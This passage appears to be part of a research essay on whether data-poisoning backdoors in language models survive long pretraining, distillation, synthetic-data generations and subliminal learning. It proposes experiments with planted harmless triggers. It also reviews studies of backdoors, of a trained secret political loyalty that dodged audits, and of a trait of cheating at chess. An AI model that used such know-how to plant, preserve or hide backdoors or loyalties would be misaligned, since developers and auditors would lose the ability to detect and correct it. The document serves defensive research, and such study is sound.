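The obvious way for a new model to learn a backdoor from text that a backdoored model wrote is through examples of the triggered response. A rare trigger limits how many of these examples the text contains.

### How many triggered examples to expect

As in deployment, the expected number of triggered responses is the number of prompts times q times r, where q is the share of prompts that contain the trigger and r is the probability that such a prompt gets the triggered response. The chance that there are none is about e^(−expected number).

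If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and the model always responds to it with the backdoor behavior, a set of a million generated answers will contain one triggered example on average, and 37% of such sets will contain none. The developer would need to generate 250 million answers to expect 250 triggered examples, the number of poisoned documents that worked in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs.

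More poison in the first model's training data can raise r to at most 1 and has no effect on q. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, estimated q for several known attacks, including one that made a model praise Donald Trump. In public sets of training prompts, between 0% and 0.24% of the prompts touched on an attack's subject. When poisoned models answered ordinary prompts, less than 0.1% of their output was poisoned. Liang and colleagues concluded that models trained on such text are unlikely to inherit these attacks.

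That conclusion is based on the share of poisoned examples, but their number may matter more. The set with 0.24% relevant prompts had 939,343 prompts in total, so about 2,250 could have led to a poisoned answer. The protection is therefore strong when the trigger is a nonsense phrase but much weaker when it is a topic people ask about.

### Model collapse

A developer might instead have the model write a whole new corpus. If the model reproduced the frequencies in its training data exactly, a corpus of the same size would again contain about 250 poisoned documents.

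When a model generates M samples, anything with a probability below one in M is expected to appear less than once. If it doesn't appear at all, the next model has no examples of it to learn from. Over many generations, this sampling variation can eliminate rare content. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls the process model collapse. In the early stage, models lose rare content, and in the late stage, their output narrows until it barely resembles the original data.

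The table gives the chance that a pattern has disappeared, assuming every model copies frequencies exactly and writes a corpus of the same size.

| Examples in the first corpus | Gone after 1 generation | Gone after 5 | Gone after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 250 | practically 0% | practically 0% | practically 0% |

Chance alone would therefore not remove a backdoor with 250 examples in any realistic number of generations. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) likewise found that forgetting is slow for simple distributions with many samples.

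Real models don't copy frequencies exactly, and sampling settings that favour likely tokens make rare text even rarer. If each generation lost 20% of the poisoned documents, 250 would shrink to about 82 after five generations, fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then trained each successor on text generated by the previous model. When the successors saw none of the original articles, perplexity on real text rose by 20 to 28 points from a starting value of 34. When each generation kept a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly, although those models also trained for twice as many passes. They generated text with beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations, so their models probably lost rare content faster than they would have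 with ordinary sampling.

Later papers reach different conclusions about whether real data prevents collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that developers can avoid collapse by adding generated data to the original data instead of replacing it. According to *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), collapse generally persists in a mixture unless the generated share shrinks towards zero. The two results may be compatible, because the first concerns whether errors keep growing from one model generation to the next, while the second compares the mixture with purely real data. Errors could stop growing and still be higher than with real data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) derives a threshold for the weight of newly collected real data, above which collapse does not occur.

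Average error would hardly change if a model lost one backdoor. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) uses a more relevant measure, the chance that a model's coverage of some rare content falls below a set fraction of its original level within a given number of generations.

A drawback of keeping the original data is that it includes the poisoned documents. A developer who adds generated text to the full original corpus trains the new model on all 250 of them, whatever the old model generated. A random tenth of the corpus would contain about 25 of them.

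### Distillation from a backdoored teacher

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The student can train on text sampled from the teacher or learn to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, which contain more information. Image classifiers can inherit backdoors through distillation, but most of the evidence suggests that language models do not.

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested six backdoored versions of Llama 2, an older chat model from Meta. Each was meant to comply with harmful requests when its trigger was present. The researchers used each backdoored model as a teacher and trained a student, a clean Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, to match the teacher's probabilities on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. They then gave teachers and students 300 harmful requests, apparently with one response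 to each.

With the trigger present, the teachers complied with 10.3% to 93.3% of the requests and the students with 0.7% to 5.7%. For three of the six backdoors, the students complied no more often with the trigger than without it. For the other three, the trigger raised compliance by at most 3 percentage points, or nine requests out of 300.

De Muri and colleagues say the backdoors failed to pass to the student models because the triggers were rare. The trigger tokens appeared in only about 1% of the Alpaca instructions or not at all, so the students had few or no examples from which to learn the backdoor. Backdoors with more common triggers did pass to students in the same study, which supports this explanation.

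Five of the six teachers had attack success rates below 37% and so had little to pass on, which weakens the negative result. The sixth provides stronger evidence, since the rate fell from 93.3% in the teacher to 2.0% in the student. But that teacher also complied with 12.7% of harmful requests when the trigger was absent, so it was not a clean example of a backdoor. The students' own safety training may also have made compliance with harmful requests hard to transfer.

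Students also inherit little of what their teachers memorise. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million web passages and distilled it into a 1.4-billion-parameter student using the same passages. The teacher could reproduce 1,955 passages that a small model trained without distillation could not. The student could reproduce only 18 of them, even though all 1,955 were in its training data.

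Students trained on text written by the teacher inherited 2.7 times as many of these passages as students trained to match its probabilities. De Muri and colleagues tested only probability matching, so their result may not carry over fully to generated text. However, *The Canary's Echo* (2025) reports that rare planted strings, which work well for testing what a model has memorised, are poor at revealing leaks through the text it generates.

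Distillation may remove a backdoor that earlier training only suppressed. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean and then suppressed its Korean. A little fine-tuning on Korean text quickly restored the ability. When they distilled the suppressed model into a student with random initial weights, the student relearned Korean much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model never trained on Korean.

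Korean made up half of that model's training data, so it was not a rare pattern, but the reasoning should also apply to a dormant backdoor if the student starts from randomly initialized weights. Many developers instead start the student from an existing pretrained model, and if that model is poisoned, the student has the backdoor before distillation begins.

### Subliminal learning

The main exception to the claim that backdoors need triggered examples is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered. Here, a model passes on a trait through text that has no apparent connection with it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenter instructs a teacher model to love cats, has it continue sequences of numbers, and discards any answer that contains anything but numbers. A student fine-tuned on the remaining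 answers may say that its favourite animal is the cat.

The effect is real, but its strength depends heavily on the training set-up. Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect was an artefact of LoRA because it disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no effect with full fine-tuning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) explains most of the disagreement. With 25,800 number sequences, a student trained with the smallest possible LoRA adapter named the cat 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

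Transfer can also depend on the prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student model named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when the prompt began with the same standard instructions as in fine-tuning, and in 12.9% without them. The original model named it in 8.9%.

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect did not occur when teacher and student came from different base models. They proved that if both start from the same weights and certain other conditions hold, a small step towards the teacher's outputs on any text also moves the student towards the teacher in general.

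Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared base is not necessary but helps a great deal when the student learns from number sequences. In models with 160 million parameters, 97% of students with the same base as their teacher had a stronger preference for the teacher's favourite animal than any control model. The figure was 19% when the two models had different initial weights and read their pretraining data in a different order. Among the students that beat every control, the median rise in the probability of that animal was 35.3 percentage points with a shared base and 0.8 without one. When students learned by matching the teacher's probabilities instead, a shared base gave no consistent advantage.

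### A triggered behaviour passed through numbers

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether a backdoor, which needs a trigger, can pass to a student in the same way as a general trait like a preference for cats. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, then trained students from the same base model on 90,000 of its number sequences. The students matched the teacher's probabilities for number tokens and saw neither names nor French.

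The students answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with a female name, compared with 95.5% for the teachers. Neither answered in French to any of the other prompts. The student figure is an average over three students, which ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%, with one response per prompt. The students also answered in French to female names that the teachers had not seen in training, so they had learned something about the category.

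Transfer through generated text alone was much harder. A student trained only on numbers sampled from a different teacher with the same backdoor gave its first French answer after about 3.4 million examples, and its rate of French answers was 8.5% at the end of training. The main result also depended on an unusual choice of which weights to train. With a more standard choice, the rate never exceeded 1.0%.

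Dubiński and colleagues' result is good evidence that a student can learn a backdoor without any triggered examples. However, female names are common, and 9% of the teacher's fine-tuning examples paired one with a French answer. The table compares this result with those for general traits and rare triggers, as percentages of responses (or of games, for chess).

| Behaviour | Trigger | What the student learned from | Teacher | Student |
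|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the cat as its favourite animal | none | 25,800 number sequences | instructed to love cats | 3% to 87% |
| Trying to cheat at chess | none | probabilities on 100,000 number sequences | nearly 100% | 58.3% |
| Answering in French | female names | probabilities on 90,000 number sequences | 95.5% | 23.5% |
| Complying with harmful requests | rare tokens | probabilities on ordinary instructions | 10.3% to 93.3% | 0.7% to 5.7% |

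The formula for a clean step suggests why a rare trigger should make this kind of transfer harder. When a student learns from a teacher's probabilities on some ordinary text, it becomes

change in the student's triggered score ≈ learning rate × similarity × (teacher's probability − student's probability)

The similarity is between the triggered input and the ordinary text, and both probabilities are for the ordinary text. Suppose the student starts out identical to the teacher but without the backdoor. If the backdoor affects the teacher only when the trigger is present, the two probabilities are equal and nothing passes to the student. If the backdoor also slightly changes how the teacher continues a list of numbers, the probabilities differ and the student can learn from the difference.

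Clean training would therefore not weaken a backdoor isolated from ordinary text, but such a backdoor also wouldn't spread to models trained on generated text. More overlap with ordinary text makes a backdoor easier to pass on and easier for clean training to weaken. The fine-tuned rule about female names probably overlapped with ordinary text far more than a nonsense phrase from 250 pretraining documents would, though nobody seems to have measured this.

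Subliminal learning may also add little to the danger from pretraining backdoors. A student that shares the teacher's poisoned base model already has whatever backdoor that model learned. Subliminal learning could pass the backdoor to a student whose base model was pretrained separately, but number sequences transmitted even simple preferences only weakly to such students.

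## What a decisive proof of concept would have to show

Nobody has published a test that follows a few hundred poisoned documents through pretraining on trillions of tokens and into a finished assistant. The clearest prediction of the forgetting argument is about that case, but most of the evidence against it comes from much shorter training. A decisive experiment would train for that long, and both sides would agree beforehand which results would count against their position.

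### An experiment that either side could lose

A decisive experiment should mainly vary the size of the corpus while holding the model size and the poison count fixed. Souly and colleagues did this only over a fourfold range. For example, researchers could train three 1.5-billion-parameter models on corpora of different sizes, with 250 poisoned documents spread evenly through each corpus. The table shows the total effect that would be left at the end of training, measured in fresh exposures, if each document's effect halved every 80 billion tokens.

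| Corpus | Tokens per parameter | Total left with fading | Total left without fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion tokens | 20 | 220 | 250 |
| 300 billion tokens | 200 | 89 | 250 |
| 3 trillion tokens | 2,000 | 10 | 250 |

A total just under 100 was too small in Souly and colleagues' smallest corpus. If backdoors fade, this one should therefore work in the first model, be doubtful in the second and fail in the third. Longer training is essential because both sides predict success at 20 tokens per parameter. If all three models learn the backdoor equally well, the forgetting side is wrong about this kind of backdoor. If the backdoor fails only in the third model, clean text protects against it, and a fixed number of poisoned documents isn't enough.

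Limited capacity would also predict a failure at 3 trillion tokens, because Gu and colleagues' formula implies that a model of this size needs roughly 800 documents in such a corpus. Training a model ten times larger on the same corpus would help separate the two explanations. The larger model would need only about 55 documents according to the formula, while fading would still leave a total of 10. The test wouldn't fully separate the explanations, because a larger model also learns more from each document.

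A backdoor's failure means little unless it could have worked. Each corpus should also contain a second backdoor, planted in about 25,000 documents, which is enough to succeed on either view. If that one fails too, the problem is in the poisoned texts or the test.

The experiment needs an unpoisoned model as a control. Dummy triggers, which resemble the real ones but never appear in the training data, provide a check within the poisoned model that takes less compute. In their study of Gaperon, Lasnier and colleagues made ten dummy triggers for each language, each with the same number of tokens as the real trigger. Researchers could write a large set of triggers and randomly choose which ones to plant, using the rest as dummies.

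One model can hold many backdoors, so a single run could test several triggers, responses and numbers of poisoned examples. But Huang and colleagues found that planting a second backdoor often stopped the first from working, so a few runs should contain only one.

**Placement.** Spreading the poisoned documents evenly through the corpus tests whether their effects add up, while placing them early tests whether those effects last. If all 250 fall in the first tenth of the 3-trillion-token corpus, the model then trains on 2.7 trillion clean tokens, or about 34 half-lives. Fading at that rate would leave almost nothing of the backdoor, so any surviving response would be evidence against that rate. If the backdoor works when the documents are spread evenly but disappears when they are placed early, that would support the claim that rare backdoors are forgotten, though an attacker whose documents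 land at random positions would still succeed.

The experiment should put the rare trigger and the ordinary one in the same requests and pair both with the same response, which Hu and colleagues did not do. Clean text will often contain the ordinary trigger followed by something other than that response, so if contradiction drives forgetting, the ordinary trigger should weaken first. If the rare one fades just as fast, general interference is the better explanation.

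The responses should range from easy ones, such as switching to German, to harder but equally harmless ones, such as writing every answer as a conversation between two invented characters. If 250 documents are enough for German but not for the conversation, the near-constant count holds only for easy responses. Harmless responses also make the experiment cleaner because, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, training a model on harmful ones can change its behaviour even without the trigger.

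After pretraining, the models should go through the same post-training as a current assistant, including a stage on high-quality text, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and a long run of reinforcement learning. One version of this pipeline should penalise the triggered response, as refusal training penalises harmful answers, and another should leave it alone. If the backdoor disappeared only when the response was penalised, that would mean ordinary post-training offers little protection against responses nobody thought to penalise.

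**Sampling.** Testers should sample at the settings that users get and again at a temperature of 1 without top-k or top-p. If the response appears only in the second test, sampling is hiding it. The number of draws matters too. To have a 95% chance of seeing a response with probability r at least once, a tester needs

number of draws = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − r)

A tester needs about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing a response that occurs once in 1,000 draws. If the response appears in none of them, the tester can be 95% confident that its rate is below 1 in 1,000 at the sampling settings used. Drawing once on each of 3,000 prompts is better than drawing 32 times on each of 94, because the rate can vary a lot between prompts.

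It takes more draws to show that a rate of 1 in 1,000 is higher than the rate for dummy triggers. With 10,000 draws for each trigger, the real one would produce about ten backdoor responses on average, and at least five about 97% of the time. If the two triggers had the same rate, a result of five for the real trigger and none for the dummy would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But extra draws can't replace extra training runs, because runs of the same set-up can differ as widely as Hu and colleagues' did.

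**Relearning.** Finally, the researchers would run a relearning test on the finished model and the unpoisoned one, using both the planted trigger and dummy triggers. If the planted trigger had no advantage, the claim that the model forgot the backdoor would hold, even if the response was strong early in training. The claim would fail if the model needed far fewer examples to relearn the planted trigger, even with a final attack success rate of zero.

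A model might also relearn the backdoor faster simply because it has read the trigger phrase before. Some of the dummy triggers should therefore appear in the corpus as often as the real one, followed by ordinary text.

### Gaperon

The closest public precedent is *Gaperon*, in which French researchers planted two backdoors in models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. One three-word Latin phrase switched the output from English to French, and another switched it to German. Each backdoor used 25,600 poisoned samples, which the UK AI Security Institute supplied. The samples were spread through the pretraining data, and each appeared once in training. The researchers tested each trigger on 1,000 newer web texts, apparently with one continuation per text.

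| Model | Tokens read | Tokens per parameter | Published trigger share | French switch | German switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3 trillion | 2,000 | 0.0000333% | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 4 trillion | 500 | 0.000025% | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 2 trillion | 83 | 0.00005% | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The developers give a range of 2 to 4 trillion tokens, and the trigger shares imply the figure for each model. Taken literally, the shares come to about a million tokens, or 20 for each of the 51,200 samples. That is enough for a trigger phrase but not for the text around it, so the shares may cover little more than the triggers. If the percent sign is a mistake and the shares are fractions, each sample has about 2,000 tokens, close to the 1,680 in Souly and colleagues' documents. The poison share would then be between 0.0025% and 0.005%.

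These results refute the simplest version of the forgetting argument, that a tiny share of a huge corpus has no effect on the model. Even the smallest model learned both switches when trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter, where limited capacity should constrain learning most.

But Gaperon doesn't test whether a few hundred documents are enough. With 25,600 samples in 3 trillion tokens, each trigger appeared about once per 117 million tokens, compared with about once per billion in Souly and colleagues' largest corpus. At a half-life of 80 billion tokens, the fading model predicts that the smallest Gaperon model would retain the equivalent of nearly 1,000 fresh exposures, enough for the backdoor to work. Repeating the run with 250 samples would be a better test, because the predictions with and without fading would then differ.

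The result for a language switch may not carry over to other responses. Lasnier and colleagues found that the triggers use many of the attention heads that normally control the output language. However, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* traced the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model and concluded that its signal travels in a form that ordinary language processing does not interfere with. If so, clean text may have done little to disturb that part of the backdoor. Neither analysis covers a response that the model can't already produce.

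The developers also released fine-tuned versions of some of the models but did not publish separate activation rates for them. There is also no unpoisoned Gaperon for comparison, because every model in the family was trained on planted data. Other researchers could fill much of this gap, since the fine-tuned weights are public. They could use dummy triggers as a control in place of an unpoisoned model, and test saved checkpoints to find when each switch began to work.

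### Harmless backdoors in large training runs

*Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* proposes that developers routinely plant harmless backdoors in their large pretraining runs, using several different proportions of poisoned data, and test them at the end of the whole pipeline. A large run is far too expensive to repeat for a poisoning study, but adding a few hundred documents to a run that will happen anyway costs almost nothing. The planted backdoors would also give researchers known targets for testing detection methods.

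At least one developer besides the Gaperon team has done this. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, built by a group of Swiss institutions and trained on 15 trillion tokens. The developers used 50 poisoned conversations, each included twice, to plant a trigger that should make the model answer an English question in German. They chose a harmless behaviour that later training could easily overwrite.

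The Apertus pretraining mixture contained the poison only during the first part of training, up to about 7 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 8.8 trillion for the larger. The models then trained on at least 6 trillion more tokens and went through clean post-training. This makes Apertus the closest match to the early-placement test, with 1,875 tokens per parameter for the smaller model. The team does not seem to have published an activation rate.

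A failure would tell us little, because it would be consistent with both views. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 poisoned documents failed to implant a backdoor even in a corpus of 6 billion tokens. A success would be very hard to explain if models forget rare backdoors, because the exposures were at least roughly 70 billion tokens apart and trillions of clean tokens followed them.

A relearning test on Apertus could be informative even if the trigger now does nothing. The weights, intermediate checkpoints and poisoned texts are public, so anyone could compare the planted trigger with dummy ones. However, the developers left about 2% of tokens out of the loss to stop the models from reciting their training data. This probably had little effect on a link taught through 50 different conversations, but it is another reason to be careful about a negative result.

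The same corpus contains false statements about Pokémon, with 50 documents for each. Other text in the corpus contradicts these statements, but hardly any would contradict the German trigger. If clean text causes forgetting by contradicting what the model learned, the false statements should leave less of a trace than the trigger. The responses also differ between the two cases, so this comparison would only be suggestive.

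The proposed experiment would take far less computation than training the larger Apertus model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10²² operations. The larger Apertus model took 6.7 × 10²⁴, about 250 times as many, so a dozen of the small runs would take about 5% as much computation.

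### Accidental evidence from released models

Rare texts also get into training data by accident, and researchers can check what models remember of them. Leaked benchmark questions are the best-documented case. *Gaperon* searched the training data of OLMo 2, a fully open model family, for questions from HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the right ending for a short text. Of the questions based on WikiHow articles, 19% appeared word for word with the correct ending, typically about 12 times each.

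The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 4.3 percentage points higher on those questions than on WikiHow questions in general. Most other models also scored higher on them, but by less, and the gap was 0.5 points for a Llama model of similar size. About a dozen copies may therefore have had a small lasting effect on OLMo 2. The developers call the evidence unclear because the other models could have been trained on the same articles.

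A similar check on MMLU, a large exam covering many subjects, shows that such comparisons can mislead. About 24% of its questions appeared in OLMo 2's training data, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 6.2 points higher on those than on the rest. But one of the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon models, trained on different data, scored higher on the same questions by exactly the same margin. The leaked questions may be easier, or they may also have appeared in the Gaperon model's training data.

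Some benchmark publishers put a unique string in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data. A model that reproduces such a string has clearly retained something rare and useless. But these accidental leaks can't settle the dispute over how many copies are needed or how recent they must be, because outsiders rarely know how many copies the model was trained on, or when.

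### Hidden loyalties

Some researchers worry most about a model that secretly works for a particular person or organisation, which is very different from a model that switches to German. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) distinguishes a loyalty that a password activates from one that operates all the time. It proposes contests in which one team poisons a model and another tries to detect or remove the poison, with the amount of information defenders have about the training data varying between contests.

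These contests would test detection more than forgetting. The attacking team may insert large quantities of poison at any point in training, so a win would not show that a few poisoned examples are enough. One proposed defence is to plant other passwords and then train them all out. Bouger and colleagues and Huang and colleagues later tried something similar on simpler backdoors, and it often worked, but loyalties may behave differently.

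The only direct evidence on how much data it takes to train a secret loyalty into a model comes from fine-tuning. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained chat models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme acts that would help one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. After training on about 60,000 conversations, including examples of when to refuse, all three models showed the behaviour in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition and at most 2.5% of those that did not.

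For comparison, they gave the 7-billion-parameter model an ordinary backdoor with a fixed phrase and a fixed reply. It reached a 100% success rate after fewer than 900 examples. The loyalty needed about 67 times as much data and was still less reliable. If the same ratio held in pretraining, an attack that needs 250 documents to make a model produce gibberish would need about 17,000 to instil a narrow loyalty. Nobody knows whether the ratio holds, but the gap is a good reason not to assume that results from gibberish attacks apply to loyalties.

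Lamerton and Roger also diluted the poison with ordinary conversations, to 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the data. The loyalty appeared in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of suitable conversations, with no clear trend. Because they kept the number of poisoned exposures at about 48,000 throughout, the result supports the view that extra clean data doesn't weaken a conditional behaviour, but they didn't test whether a few hundred exposures would work.

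The behaviour was also fragile. When an automated auditor that knew both the politician and the condition held the conversations, the three main models showed the behaviour in 40% to 50% of cases and the diluted models in at most 3%. A model can evidently learn a narrow habit that matches its training conversations without acquiring a general loyalty.

Although the loyalty was fragile, auditors who didn't know which politician it favoured never detected it with any of five questioning methods. Forethought had suggested in January 2026 that such audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in current models. That may be true of broader loyalties than this one.

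A loyalty that is always active should be harder to plant with a few poisoned examples, because ordinary text constantly contradicts it, as it does the broad shifts in attitude that Draganov and colleagues studied. A loyalty triggered by a password avoids that contradiction, but the model must still learn a complicated response.

The main experiment could test both by adding a harmless loyalty, such as a preference for an invented charity, with and without a trigger. Counts of 250, 2,500 and 25,000 documents would cover the range that the fine-tuning results suggest. If 250 documents produced a preference that carried over to new situations and survived post-training, that would strongly support the case for persistence. If even 25,000 produced only stock phrases, we could infer little about hidden loyalties from the near-constant count.

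Even if a small number of documents don't produce a loyalty by themselves, they might help a model learn one faster from later poisoned data, much as a model relearns a suppressed backdoor faster. Comparing how many fine-tuning examples the poisoned and unpoisoned models need to learn the loyalty would test this too.

### Which requirements existing studies meet

The table covers five studies that planted backdoors during pretraining. Lamerton and Roger's experiment is not in it because they used only fine-tuning.

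| Requirement | Souly and colleagues | *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* | Hu and colleagues | *Gaperon* | Hernández-Cano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses | yes | some | no | yes | yes |
| Fixed count in growing corpora | fourfold growth at a fixed model size | no | no, one corpus size in the main experiment | only across different models | no |
| Far more than 20 tokens per parameter | no, at most 40 | up to 166 | up to 167 | 83 to 2,000 | 214 to 1,875 |
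| Early and even placement | even, plus short clean training afterwards | even | even | even | early |
| Rare and ordinary triggers | rare | rare | both | rare | rare |
| Simple and complex responses | simple | both | one shell command | simple | simple |
| Full modern post-training | simulated | two stages | three short stages | no published result | no published result |
| Unpoisoned control | texts without the trigger | yes | yes | none | none reported |
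| Deployment sampling | one draw | up to ten draws | 32 draws at typical settings | not reported | no published result |
| Relearning test | no | no | no | no | no |
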